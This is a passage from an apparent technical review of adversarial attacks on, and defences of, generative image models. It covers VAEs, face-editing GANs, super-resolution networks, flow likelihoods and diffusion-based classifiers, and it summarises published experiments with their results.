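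In *Type I Attack for Generative Models* (2020), Sun, Chen and colleagues extended the idea to VAEs and to StyleGAN, a GAN that generates detailed faces. The attack on a VAE moves the input away from the original image while keeping the reconstruction nearly the same. On MNIST, it changed the input by 0.611 per pixel (root mean square, on a scale from 0 to 1) and the reconstruction by only 0.059. On SVHN, the figures were 0.270 and 0.021. Both changes in the reconstruction were smaller than the VAE's ordinary reconstruction error. The altered inputs looked like noise, but the VAE still produced a clean digit.

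Compression makes some of this unavoidable. An encoder that turns 784 pixels into 50 numbers cannot register most of the ways an image can change, so some very different images must have nearly the same code. A person would still call it a mistake to produce a clean digit from noise, but the change to the input is far too large for an adversarial example in the usual sense.

StyleGAN converts its random code into a vector, w, which controls the style of the picture. Sun's team changed w while keeping the face almost the same. Pixel values changed by 0.049 on average, and two face-recognition systems treated the faces before and after the attack as the same person. It is unclear how far w moved, because the paper's text gives deviations above 150% but its table gives an average of 0.188. Even a large change in w would not clearly be a failure, since nothing requires different vectors to produce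 different faces.

There is less evidence of adversarial examples in GAN generators than in VAE encoders. Kos and colleagues showed that a limited change to a readable digit could make a VAE-GAN reconstruct another digit. Neither Pasquini's team nor Sun's produced an equivalent result for a generator that takes only a latent code.

### GANs that edit photographs

Some GANs take a photograph and return an edited version, for example with different hair or a smile. Attacks on these GANs best fit the usual definition of an adversarial example, because a person can see both that the input has barely changed and that the output is wrong. Many of the attackers want to protect people from deepfakes. If someone slightly alters a photograph of themselves in this way before publishing it, deepfake software may return a ruined picture.

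Ruiz, Bargal and Sclaroff (2020), in *Disrupting Deepfakes*, attacked four such networks by solving

maximise ‖G(x + η) − G(x)‖² subject to ‖η‖∞ ≤ 0.05

They counted an attack as successful if the mean squared change in the output was at least 0.05, a level of damage they found very noticeable. They do not state the pixel scale, but some average differences exceed 1, so the outputs probably run from −1 to 1. If the inputs have the same range, the budget is about six of the 255 steps in an image file. The table shows the success rates.

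| Network | What it does | One step | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarGAN | Changes hair colour, gender or age | 100% | 100% |
| pix2pixHD | Turns maps of labelled objects into street scenes | 96% | 100% |
| CycleGAN | Turns zebras into horses | 21% | 100% |
| CycleGAN | Turns photographs into Monet paintings | 22% | 100% |
| GANimation | Changes facial expressions | 0% | 34.9% |
| GANimation, budget doubled | Changes facial expressions | 1.5% | 93.9% |

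The 20-step attack changed StarGAN's output by more than half the pixel range on average. GANimation's resistance may come from its attention mask, which selects the parts of the photograph to replace, so a perturbation can spoil less of the picture.

Ruiz and colleagues also adapted the latent attack of Kos and colleagues to StarGAN's internal layers. Depending on the layer, it produced a mean squared change of 0.22 to 0.82, compared with 1.37 for an attack on the output with the same budget and number of steps. Testing only attacks on internal activations would have understated the weakness, as with DRAW.

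The two defences worked much better together than alone. Ruiz's team retrained StarGAN with perturbed images for both the generator and the discriminator, which lowered the success rate of a ten-step PGD attack from 100% to 87.6%. Blurring the input instead lowered it to 89.2% when the attacker knew about the blur. Using both defences lowered it to 37.2%.

Later networks are also vulnerable. In *Diffusion-Guided Adversarial Perturbation Injection for Generalizable Defense Against Facial Manipulations* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026), an attack from Ruiz's 2020 study succeeded on 89.2% of CelebA faces against the attribute editor AttGAN, 70.0% against another editor, HiSD, and 91.5% against SimSwap, which swaps one person's face for another's. Li's team also introduced AEGIS, an attack that adds the perturbation gradually while a diffusion model redraws the face. Its success rates on the same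 three networks were 77.4%, 94.5% and 100%. AEGIS has no fixed limit per pixel, so these rates do not correspond to a particular ε, but its average changes were between five and eight steps on the 255-step scale.

Li and colleagues also tested transfer between three face editors. Venom, an attack from 2021, disrupted FPGAN 91.6% of the time and AttentionGAN 70.0% of the time with perturbations made for StarGAN. Its perturbations for AttentionGAN disrupted StarGAN only 43.2% of the time and FPGAN 18.4%. By contrast, AEGIS perturbations made for StarGAN worked on the other two networks no more than 30% of the time, while those made for AttentionGAN worked on StarGAN 70.4% of the time, slightly more often than on AttentionGAN itself. Transfer depends on the attack as well as on the two networks. The study's figures for a third attack, RUIP, are hard to trust. The study reports a 100% success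 rate on AttentionGAN with an average output change of 0.000, although success requires a change above 0.05.

### Does GAN training make a network more fragile?

Super-resolution networks, which turn a small image into a larger and sharper one, allow a more direct test of the effect of GAN training because developers can train the same network with or without a discriminator. *Evaluating Robustness of Deep Image Super-Resolution Against Adversarial Attacks* (Choi, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) compared ESRGAN, trained with a discriminator, to RRDB, an identical network trained without one.

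They allowed changes of up to 8/255 and measured the damage by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) between the outputs before and after the attack, where lower values mean more damage. On a set of 100 photographs, RRDB scored 14.6 decibels and ESRGAN 9.6, which correspond to root-mean-square errors of about 19% and 33% of the pixel range. Choi's team suggest that GAN training teaches a network to add sharp texture, and that the network therefore also turns small perturbations into false texture.

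However, networks trained without a discriminator were also fragile. One of them, EDSR, turned an input error of about 0.9% into an output error of 14% on another test set. Bicubic interpolation, a fixed formula for enlarging images, did not amplify the perturbations this way.

Choi and colleagues found that transfer depended heavily on the network tested. Perturbations made for any of the seven other networks caused errors of 11% to 17% in ESRGAN. None of them lowered the output of CARN-M, the smallest network, below 33 decibels, and the team regard images above 30 as visually identical. ESRGAN is so sensitive that it might also amplify random noise, so some of its error may not reflect a weakness shared with the other networks.

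Dai and Jiang (2026), in *RefSR-Adv*, attacked networks that sharpen a small image using texture from a second, high-resolution reference photograph. They changed only the reference. With a budget of 8/255, the attack lowered the PSNR of DATSR, a transformer-based network, from 27.8 to 17.1 decibels, measured against the true high-resolution image. Gaussian noise, tested as a control, lowered it by 0.14 decibels. The attack did more damage the more closely the reference resembled the small image, because the network took more texture from it.

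Dai and Jiang also trained each network without the discriminator or a second loss that rewards realistic texture. On the same test set, this reduced the attack's damage from 5.0 to 2.8 decibels for one network and by half a decibel or less for two others, but slightly increased it for a fourth. GAN training can therefore make the weakness worse, but it is not the main cause. These networks fail much as image classifiers do, and the results are limited evidence about generators that start from noise. Dai and Jiang describe transferring attacks between their networks as still difficult.

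### The discriminator

A discriminator is an image classifier, so the usual definition of an adversarial example applies to it. *Rob-GAN* (2018) argues by analogy that if small perturbations can fool a well-trained classifier, they can fool a discriminator too. The generator could then learn to exploit these weaknesses instead of making better pictures. When the discriminator learns to recognise one adversarial pattern, the generator can find another, so training may never converge. The paper proposes training the discriminator on adversarial examples and reports that a more robust discriminator speeds up GAN training.

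*Don't Let Your Discriminator Be Fooled* (Zhou and Krähenbühl, 2019) likewise argues that a discriminator robust to adversarial attacks gives the generator a smoother and more stable loss. Both papers treat robustness mainly as a way to improve training. Even showing directly that discriminators have adversarial examples would add little evidence that the weakness is general, because a discriminator is another image classifier.

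### Small changes that shift a flow's likelihood

Users might rely on a flow's likelihoods to detect unusual inputs such as abnormal medical scans. *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models* (Pope, Balaji and Feizi, 2019) tested whether small perturbations could make a flow assign a very low likelihood to a normal image.

They began with a linear flow, which gives the data a Gaussian distribution. If an image starts at the mean and moves a distance ε in a direction in which the data has variance λ, its log-likelihood falls by

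ε² / 2λ

so the best attack moves in the direction in which the data varies least. Suppose ε is 0.1. In a direction with a standard deviation of 1, the log-likelihood falls by 0.005, which is negligible. In a direction with a standard deviation of 0.01, it falls by 50, and the likelihood shrinks by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹. Photographs have many directions of low variance, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values.

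For nonlinear flows, Pope's team ran PGD on the log-likelihood. They report bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image. Lower numbers mean a higher likelihood, and a model that assigned equal probability to all 256 levels of each value would score 8. The table shows the scores of three versions of the flow model Glow on CIFAR-10, with a column for each attack budget, in steps on the 0 to 255 scale.

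| Training images | No attack | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 3.4 | 6.3 | 14 | 320 | 2,000,000 |
| Perturbed only | 4.7 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| Clean and perturbed | 3.6 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 5.9 |

Changing each value by two steps, which few people would notice, was enough to make a typical test image less likely under the model than under random guessing. The size of the effect varies between datasets. For a Glow model trained on bedroom pictures, changes of up to 8 steps per value raised the score from 2.4 to 27.0.

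A flow should assign a somewhat lower likelihood to a perturbed image, since real photographs seldom contain such noise. Random noise of the same size is therefore a better baseline than the unaltered image. On RealNVP, another flow, random noise raised the score for celebrity faces from 2.9 to 5.8, where a higher score means a lower likelihood, while 50 rounds of PGD raised it to 24.9. Most of the increase under attack therefore came from the direction of the perturbation rather than its size.

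Pope and colleagues also reversed the attack, changing images of random noise by up to 8 steps to raise their likelihood. One image scored 4.2 bits, close to the score of a normal CIFAR-10 picture, although it still looked like noise.

Training on a mixture of clean and perturbed images removed most of the weakness and only slightly reduced the likelihood of clean images. This is promising but not conclusive, because a longer or better attack might do more damage to the retrained Glow models. On RealNVP, the damage kept growing between 10 and 50 rounds of PGD.

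### Higher likelihood for unfamiliar images

Flows can also give misleading likelihoods without an attack. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow on CIFAR-10, which shows animals and vehicles, and then computed likelihoods for SVHN's house numbers. The CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.46 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.39. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood, so the model gave the unfamiliar images the higher likelihood, by about 3,300 bits per image over 3,072 values. A model trained on pictures of clothing likewise gave handwritten digits a higher likelihood than clothing. The team found the same pattern in VAEs and in PixelCNN, an autoregressive image model, and averaging five Glow models did not remove it.

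Their explanation starts from the fact that the two datasets have similar average pixel values, but SVHN varies less around them. If h is the curvature of the log-likelihood at the shared average, then for a single pixel value

difference in log-likelihood ≈ ½ · h · (variance in SVHN − variance in CIFAR-10)

The variance is smaller in SVHN, so the bracket is negative. Nalisnick and colleagues show that, for a simplified version of Glow, h is also negative whatever weights the model learns. The product is therefore positive, so the formula predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN. It also predicts that moving an image's pixels towards grey raises its likelihood, which they confirmed on both datasets.

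A model can assign high likelihood to images that it would rarely generate. In a Gaussian distribution with 3,072 dimensions, the density is highest at the mean, but almost every sample lies about 55 standard deviations away from it, because there is far more volume at that distance. House numbers may similarly occupy a region of high density but very small volume. Nalisnick's team therefore do not call the result a defect in the models.

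It is not an adversarial example either. The house numbers were unaltered, and no small change separates an image with a sensible likelihood from one with a misleading likelihood. Nalisnick and colleagues also distinguish their ordinary test images from inputs that an attacker designs for a particular model. The failures are related because in both, the likelihood depends heavily on low-level pixel statistics and only weakly on what the picture shows. This dependence lets an attacker change the likelihood of a frog image by adding a faint pattern, and it also raises the likelihood of unaltered house numbers.

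## Classifiers built from generative models, 2018 to 2026

Image classifiers are usually discriminative, meaning they learn only to tell labels apart. They can rely on any pattern, however faint, that separates cats from dogs in the training images, and training does little to control their answers on images unlike those. A generative classifier learns what images with each label look like and picks the label that best explains the whole image. Starting in 2018, several teams built such classifiers from VAEs, flows and diffusion models. If discriminative training causes adversarial examples, these classifiers should be much harder to fool.

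### The argument from Bayes' rule

From the likelihoods p(x|y), Bayes' rule gives each label the probability

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / Σ p(x|c) p(c)

where the sum runs over all labels c. If all labels are equally common, the classifier picks the label that gives the image the highest likelihood. Suppose the log-likelihood of a photograph is −7,000 under "cat" and −7,010 under "dog". The gap is 10 nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and it makes "cat" e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as probable as "dog".

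In *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019) explain why building a classifier from a generative model might help. A common conjecture held that adversarial examples lie far from the small region of pixel space that real images occupy. Suppose an attacker alters a cat picture until the classifier labels it "dog". If the model is perfect, either the picture has become ambiguous or its likelihood under "dog" is far below that of real dog pictures. In the second case, the classifier can reject the picture using the likelihoods it has already computed.

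The argument requires likelihoods to be accurate even for images an attacker chose. There was already some reason to doubt that they would be, since the deep Boltzmann machine that Goodfellow and colleagues tested in 2014, a generative model, had 97.5% error under attack.

### Analysis by synthesis

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, trained ten VAEs, one for each digit. Their method, analysis by synthesis (ABS), classifies an image by how well each VAE can reproduce it. Attackers can fool a VAE's encoder, so the team used the encoders only in training.

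1. Try 8,000 random latent codes in each VAE and keep the best.
2. Improve that code with 50 steps of gradient descent.
3. Score each digit by how closely the decoded picture matches the image, minus a penalty for improbable codes.
4. Turn the scores into probabilities, adding a constant so that an image no VAE can draw gets similar probabilities for all ten digits.

Because the match is measured by L2 distance, there is a limit to what an attacker can do with a small change. Ignoring the penalty, suppose the image is at distance a from the nearest picture that the correct VAE can generate, and at distance b from the nearest picture that any other VAE can generate. Moving the image by ε changes each distance by at most ε, so the label cannot change unless ε is at least (b − a)/2. If a is 3 and b is 6, the attacker has to move the image by at least 1.5. Using the full version of this argument,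 Schott and colleagues calculated an average safe distance of 0.69 on MNIST. This is a close estimate rather than a strict proof, because the calculation assumes that the search in steps 1 and 2 finds the best code.

They ran many attacks on each classifier and counted an image as misclassified if any attack succeeded. The table shows the percentage of MNIST images that each classifier got right. In the last column, the attacker could change up to 12 pixels by any amount.

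| Classifier | No attack | L2 budget 1.5 | L-infinity budget 0.3 | 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional network | 99.1 | 8 | 0 | 19 |
| The same, with pixels rounded to black or white | 98.5 | 3 | 64 | 38 |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.9 | 53 | 22 | 34 |
| Adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues | 98.8 | 35 | 88 | 0 |
| ABS | 99.0 | 80 | 8 | 78 |
| ABS, with pixels rounded to black or white | 99.0 | 39 | 77 | 82 |

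ABS was by far the best under the L2 budget, but it got only 8% right under the L-infinity budget. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 gives an L2 norm of 8.4, far beyond the distances the L2 argument covers. Rounding the pixels raised its accuracy to 77%, but most of that gain may have little to do with generative modelling, since rounding alone took an ordinary network from 0% to 64%.

The altered images that fooled ABS often looked like something between two digits. A person might hesitate over them too, so they are barely adversarial examples in the usual sense. Their ambiguity is better evidence of robustness than the percentages, because it suggests that the classifier's boundary between digits lies close to where people would draw it.

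The evidence is weaker because an attacker cannot easily differentiate through ABS's search for codes, which Schott and colleagues acknowledge may have given it an unfair advantage. They relied on estimated gradients, transferred perturbations and attacks that need only the predicted label. They also designed an attack specifically for ABS that moves the image in small steps towards the best picture from the VAE for the most likely wrong class. ABS kept 85% accuracy against this attack under the L2 budget, more than it kept against all the attacks combined.

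ABS also did not extend to photographs. In a preliminary test on CIFAR-10, it classified only 54% of unaltered images correctly.

### Deep Bayes and the attack that broke it

Li and colleagues wanted a faster method, so their "deep Bayes" classifiers keep the encoder and average over ten random codes for each label. In the most robust version, a latent code generates both the image and the label, with a separate decoder for each. Two of the fully generative versions classified fewer than half of the clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, so the team tested fully generative models on MNIST and on the easier task of telling aeroplanes from frogs. For all ten CIFAR-10 classes, they trained the generative part on features from a conventional classifier, VGG16, and clean accuracy rose to about 90%.

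On photographs of aeroplanes and frogs, the best version kept 65.6% accuracy under PGD with a budget of 0.1, a large change for such images, and 37.6% under a variant of PGD with momentum. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, it kept 30.8% under PGD but only 5.0% under the momentum variant, so even the original tests showed little robustness there. Attacks that used the model's gradients did more damage than attacks that didn't, which Li and colleagues took as evidence that gradient masking did not cause the resistance.

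Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the tests were too weak because some attacks had failed to bring accuracy to zero on MNIST even with a budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn every image a uniform grey. They examined the most robust version and found that it computes each label's score from four terms: how well the code reconstructs the image, how well it predicts the label, and two measures of how probable the code is. Only the label-prediction term varied much between labels.

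Tramèr and colleagues also found that the scores were noisy. Because the model draws only ten codes per label, it misclassified an unaltered image 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could succeed just by submitting the same picture repeatedly. They averaged over 100 codes to find perturbations that worked more reliably, and ran ordinary PGD on the label term alone. This attack reduced accuracy to below 5% on MNIST at a budget of 0.3 and on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

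The best deep Bayes detector rejects images whose label probabilities are unusual for the predicted class. It caught 20% of these attacks on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10, although they were not designed to evade it. To evade it fully on CIFAR-10, the team used the method of Sabour and colleagues to make each adversarial image's VGG16 features match those of a real image from another class. This fooled both the classifier and the detector every time. On MNIST, each adversarial example fooled both about 90% of the time. This rose to 100% when the team fixed the model's random numbers.

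These attacks are weaker evidence against generative classification than they appear from the numbers. The CIFAR-10 model depended on features from a discriminative network, and the final attack needed only those features. The MNIST model was fully generative, but its decision depended mainly on a component that predicts the label from a code, much as a discriminative classifier would. Tramèr and colleagues did not attack ABS and left it as an exercise for the reader.

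### A nearly perfect model with undetectable errors

*Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2019) proves that even a nearly perfect model of the data does not guarantee robustness to adversarial examples, so deep Bayes might have failed even with a better model of the images. The paper's counterexample relies on the fact that almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball is in its thin outer shell. In 1,000 dimensions, a ball of radius 1 takes up only about 4 × 10⁻⁴² of the volume of a ball of radius 1.1.

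The data come from two equally common classes, A and B. With numbers filled in for illustration:

- Class A has 99.99% of its points in the shell between radius 1 and 1.1. The remaining 0.01% are in the inner ball.
- Class B has almost all its points far away, between radius 2 and 3. One in ten million is in the inner ball.

A point in the inner ball is therefore 1,000 times more likely to come from A than from B. A model that describes B perfectly but spreads A evenly over the whole ball of radius 1.1 is very nearly right, because an even spread also puts almost all of A in the shell. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the data and the model is only about 0.004 nats, and the model misclassifies one point in 20,000.

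But the model gives class A almost no probability in the inner ball, so it assigns points there to B with odds of more than 10³⁴ to one. An attacker can move any class A point from the shell inwards by at most 0.1. The true label is still A, but the model confidently classifies the point as B. Since class A makes up half the data, the attack works on about half of all points.

The likelihood the model assigns to the point also rises during the attack, so a detector that rejects unlikely inputs accepts it. Fetaya and colleagues call such examples undetectable. With the numbers above, however, a detector that also rejected unusually high likelihoods would catch the attack and wrongly reject only one real point in 20,000. Li and colleagues had suggested such a limit in a footnote.

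The proof shows that accurate modelling of the data does not guarantee robustness. Experiments are needed to determine whether real image models fail this way. Fetaya and colleagues note that the construction depends on the shape of the data, not on how the model learns.

### Flow classifiers on digits and photographs

The same team trained flow classifiers based on Glow, with a separate Gaussian distribution of latent codes for each label. On CIFAR-10, training for likelihood alone gave 56.8% accuracy. Adding a classification loss raised this to 83.2%, and redesigning the latent distribution raised it to 84.0%. On MNIST, the two improved models reached 99.0% and 99.3%, respectively. Each model had a detector that rejected images with low likelihood.

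Fetaya and colleagues adapted two attacks to evade the detector as well as the classifier. They added a penalty for low likelihood to the gradient-based attack of Carlini and Wagner. They also adapted the boundary attack, which uses only the model's decisions. It starts from an image that the model already assigns to the wrong class and moves it towards the original while keeping it misclassified. For this attack, they treated "rejected" as an eleventh class and started from a real image of the target class, so that the first image would pass the detector.

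The table shows how often each attack fooled both the classifier and the detector. The L2 budget was 1.5 on MNIST and 0.13 on CIFAR-10, where 0.13 is about a quarter of the usual budget.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, with a likelihood penalty | 14% to 17% | 3% to 6% |
| Boundary attack, with "rejected" as a class | 0% | 100% |

When it was not adapted to the detector, the gradient attack fooled the MNIST classifiers every time, but the detector caught nearly all of the altered images, so the protection on MNIST came mostly from detection. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught none of the images from the modified boundary attack, although it was strict enough to reject 21% of real test images.

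To explain the difference, the team blended pairs of real images from different classes. On MNIST, the likelihood dropped between the two images, and every blend passed the detector in only 0.5% of 1,487 pairs. On CIFAR-10, every blend of all 1,179 pairs passed, and the blends were on average slightly more likely than the real images. A boundary attack has to cross this region between classes, and the CIFAR-10 detector does not reject images there.

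The team then pasted digits onto CIFAR-10 backgrounds. A flow classifier still classified 98% of the digits correctly, but blends of these images again had higher likelihood than the originals. The digits were as easy to read as on MNIST, so irrelevant background detail probably caused the failure.

### Fourteen nats against thousands

A likelihood has to account for every pixel, and the label contributes very little to it. Suppose a classifier with C labels should give the correct one a probability of at least 1 − δ. It is enough for the correct label's log-likelihood to exceed each of the others by

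log C + log((1 − δ)/δ)

With ten labels and δ = 0.00001, this is 2.3 + 11.5, or about 14 nats. Fetaya and colleagues give "about 6", which is the same quantity in base-10 logarithms.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. At about 3.5 bits per value, its log-likelihood is around −7,500 nats, so a gap of 14 nats is less than 0.2% of the total. Log-likelihoods differ much more than this between ordinary images, so an image paired with the wrong label looks no more unusual than many images paired with the right one. The rejection argument therefore fails for cats labelled as dogs. Fetaya and colleagues plotted the likelihoods of test images under the correct label and under the most likely wrong one, and the two distributions were almost the same.

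The arithmetic also explains why training does little to make a model use the label. Ignoring the label completely lowers the log-likelihood by at most log 10, or 2.3 nats per image. This is about 0.001 bits per value, too little to show in the two decimal places that papers usually report.

A 14-nat gap between the log-likelihoods under two labels is small compared with the changes an attacker can cause. When Pope and colleagues changed each colour value by one step, a Glow model's log-likelihood fell by about 6,000 nats per image. Most of such a shift would affect all labels alike, but even a slight difference between the shifts for two labels can exceed 14 nats.

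### Better likelihoods without robustness

Later models closed the gap in ordinary accuracy. JEM, an energy-based classifier from 2019, gives each pair of image and label a score that equals log p(x, y) up to an unknown constant. The constant is the same for every label, so it cancels in Bayes' rule and the model can classify without computing it. JEM reached 92.9% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports that its accuracy under attack was 8.2% at 8/255 and 26.4% at an L2 budget of 0.5.

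In *Score-Based Generative Classifiers*, Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues (2021) used a kind of diffusion model that learns the score, the direction in which an image's probability rises fastest. The model takes the label as an extra input and turns an image into pure noise step by step along a fixed, invertible path, which gives the image's likelihood under each label, as in a flow. The classifier was 95.0% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images, almost as accurate as a comparable discriminative network (95.4%). Its likelihoods were also much better than those of the Glow classifiers, at 3.11 bits per value compared with 3.53.

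The new model also corrected the fault that Fetaya and colleagues had found. Across 500 pairs of images, it generally assigned blends of the two a lower likelihood than either real image. If high likelihood between the classes had been the main cause of the weakness, the new classifier should have resisted attack.

PGD fooled the classifier on every image tested, both at 8/255 and at an L2 budget of 0.5. A single forward and backward pass took about 90 minutes on a GPU, so Zimmermann and colleagues tested only 216 images. Since the classifier got none of them right under attack, its true robust accuracy is very unlikely to be above 1.4%. The researchers also checked the attack's gradients against numerical estimates. Better likelihoods therefore did not improve robustness.

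They suggest two reasons why MNIST classifiers such as ABS did better. First, the L2 distance between two digits reflects how different they look, which is much less true of photographs. Second, ABS describes each image with a short latent code, while a score-based model's code is as large as the image.

### The Robust Diffusion Classifier

The strongest evidence for generative classifiers comes from a different way of using diffusion models. A diffusion model that takes a label as well as a noisy image should predict the noise best when the label is right. Chen and colleagues therefore add noise to the image and compare the prediction errors under the ten labels:

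p(y|x) = exp(−E(y)) / Σ exp(−E(c))

E(y) = average over t and ε of wₜ ‖ε̂(xₜ, t, y) − ε‖²

Here ε is the noise, xₜ is the image with noise at level t, ε̂ is the model's prediction of the noise, and wₜ is a weight for each noise level. Up to a small constant, −E(y) is a lower bound on log p(x|y), so the first formula approximates Bayes' rule, assuming all labels are equally common. If E is 40 for "cat" and 43 for "dog", "cat" is about 20 (e³) times as probable as "dog".

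This plain diffusion classifier got 93.55% of clean CIFAR-10 images right and 35.94% under attack at 8/255. The team then added a step called likelihood maximization. Before classifying an image, the system takes five gradient steps to lower the prediction error, changing the image by up to 8/255. The step needs no label and is meant to move an altered image back towards a region where the model's estimates are reliable. The combined system is called the Robust Diffusion Classifier (RDC).

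| Method | No attack | 8/255 | L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best adversarial training compared at 8/255 | 93.36 | 70.90 | 69.73 |
| Plain diffusion classifier | 93.55 | 35.94 | 76.95 |
| Likelihood maximization, then an ordinary classifier | 87.89 | 71.68 | 75.00 |
| RDC | 89.85 | 75.67 | 82.03 |

RDC's robust accuracy at 8/255 was 4.77 percentage points higher than that of the best adversarially trained network in the comparison, but its clean accuracy was 3.5 points lower. The test used 512 randomly chosen images, so the lead amounts to about 24 images. Adversarial training for the L2 budget reached 84.77% on that budget, slightly better than RDC, but only 53.32% at 8/255, which was much worse. RDC did well on both budgets without training on either attack.

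The table also shows that most of the result at 8/255 does not depend on Bayes' rule. Likelihood maximization followed by an ordinary discriminative classifier reached 71.68%, and replacing that classifier with the diffusion classifier added only four points. The plain diffusion classifier is the fairer test of classifying with a generative model, because it does not clean the input first. Its 35.94% is far above the results for JEM and the score-based classifier, but only about half that of adversarial training.

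### What the theorem on the optimal model shows

Chen and colleagues also worked out what a perfect diffusion model would do. Given a finite set of images, the model with the lowest possible training loss predicts the noise by looking back from the noisy image to the stored ones. For label y it uses an average x̄ of the stored images with that label, giving nearly all the weight to those closest to the noisy image. The classifier's score for the label becomes

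− average over t and ε of (αₜ/σₜ²) ‖x − x̄‖²

where αₜ/σₜ² is the ratio of signal to noise at level t. This is a soft form of nearest-neighbour classification: the label whose stored images lie closest to x wins. In the team's tests, AutoAttack never fooled this optimal classifier, at either budget.

They conclude that accurate density estimation makes classification robust. However, the optimal model fits both the training and test images, so it has memorised the correct label of every image under attack. A change of 8/255 moves an image by at most 1.74 in L2 norm. The original therefore remains the nearest stored image unless another was within about 3.5 of it, and different photographs are normally much farther apart. Because this robustness comes from memorisation, the theorem has little bearing on new images, which a real classifier has to handle.

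### How strong were the attacks on RDC?

An exact attack on RDC has to differentiate through likelihood maximization, which itself uses gradients, so it needs a lot of memory. The main attack was AutoAttack, with gradients computed as if likelihood maximization left the image unchanged. Chen and colleagues could use exact gradients only on a version with one step of likelihood maximization instead of five. That version kept 69.53% accuracy against exact gradients and 69.92% against the approximation, so the approximation barely weakened the attack. It could weaken the attack considerably more over five steps.

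They also tried an attack that searches for wrong answers with a low prediction error, which likelihood maximization would be less likely to undo. This attack was weaker, leaving accuracy at 77.54%. They also checked whether randomness was masking the gradients. The plain classifier's gradients were almost the same from one random draw to the next, with an average cosine similarity of 98.5%.

This evaluation is more careful than the one deep Bayes received, and it shows none of the usual signs of masking. But RDC's designers ran it themselves, and Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences even though the designers of nearly all of them had also used adaptive attacks.

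Under an attack that shifts pixels around instead of changing their values, the best adversarially trained network at 8/255 kept 2.93% accuracy, while the plain diffusion classifier kept 93.55%, the same as its clean accuracy. This result is hard to interpret because the diffusion classifier may be immune to such shifts, or the attack may have been unsuitable for this kind of model.

### Guarantees for diffusion classifiers

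*Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by much of the same team, proved that the plain diffusion classifier's output cannot change abruptly, because E(y) is an average over Gaussian noise. Two slightly different images produce largely overlapping sets of noisy images, so their averages must be similar, whatever the network computes. No attack within the guaranteed radius can change the classification, but that radius averages only 0.156 in L2 norm and can never exceed 0.39, while the usual CIFAR-10 budget is 0.5.

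To get larger guarantees, they used randomized smoothing. This method classifies thousands of noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. If the leading label wins a share p₁ of the votes and no other label gets more than p₂, no change smaller than

(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can alter the outcome. Here σ is the noise level, and Φ⁻¹ again converts a share into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 97.5% and p₂ = 2.5%, the safe radius is 0.25 × (1.96 + 1.96), or 0.98. The system estimates the shares from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high probability instead of certainty.

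Smoothing works only if the classifier can handle noisy images, and the original diffusion classifier could not. Chen and colleagues derived a likelihood bound for images that are already noisy and built a new classifier from it. The table shows the percentage of images that the new classifier is guaranteed to label correctly under any perturbation within each L2 radius. DensePure, an earlier system, removes the noise with a diffusion model and then labels the image with an ordinary discriminative classifier.

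| System and images | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noised diffusion classifier, CIFAR-10 | 82.2 | 70.7 | 54.5 | 38.2 |
| DensePure, CIFAR-10 | 76.6 | 64.6 | 50.4 | 37.4 |
| Noised diffusion classifier, ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels | 46.3 | 38.3 | 35.2 | 32.8 |

On CIFAR-10, the new classifier was 91.2% accurate when no guarantee was required, at the settings used for the first three radii. Each set of results comes from 512 images. The best version needs at least a hundred million network evaluations for each CIFAR-10 image.

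These guarantees do not confirm the 75.67% that RDC scored at 8/255, because they cover a different classifier and every radius in the table is below 1.74, the largest L2 norm that 8/255 allows. A guarantee at radius 0.5 does protect against changing every value by up to 2.3/255, since the L2 norm of such a change is at most 0.5.

Averaging over noise may also explain why two classifiers built from similar diffusion models differed so much in robustness. At an L2 budget of 0.5, the score-based classifier had 0% accuracy and the plain diffusion classifier had 76.95%. The score-based classifier follows a single path from the image to noise without averaging, so a small change to the image can have a large effect on its likelihood. ABS's scores change only gradually because they depend on L2 distances. Both ABS and the plain diffusion classifier did much better under L2 budgets than under L-infinity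 budgets, which allow much larger changes in L2 norm. The successful classifiers all seem to have scores that change slowly with the image. Generative modelling is one way to achieve this, but DensePure gets similar guarantees by smoothing a discriminative classifier.

*Emotion Diffusion Classifier with Adaptive Margin Discrepancy Training for Facial Expression Recognition* (2026) applies diffusion classifiers to facial expressions. It reports steady accuracy under noise and blur, and also tests the classifiers against the attacks APGD (a refined form of PGD), Square and Pixle. Two other papers use diffusion models without Bayes' rule. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) trains small discriminative classifiers on a diffusion model's internal features and finds good robustness without adversarial training. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*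 (2026) uses such features, together with generated images, to improve adversarial training. This avoids the extra computation a diffusion classifier needs for every prediction.

### Which of the four claims these classifiers weaken

The score-based classifier had no discriminative component, yet PGD fooled it on every image tested. Discriminative training is therefore not necessary for adversarial examples and cannot be their common cause. Other proposed causes remain possible.

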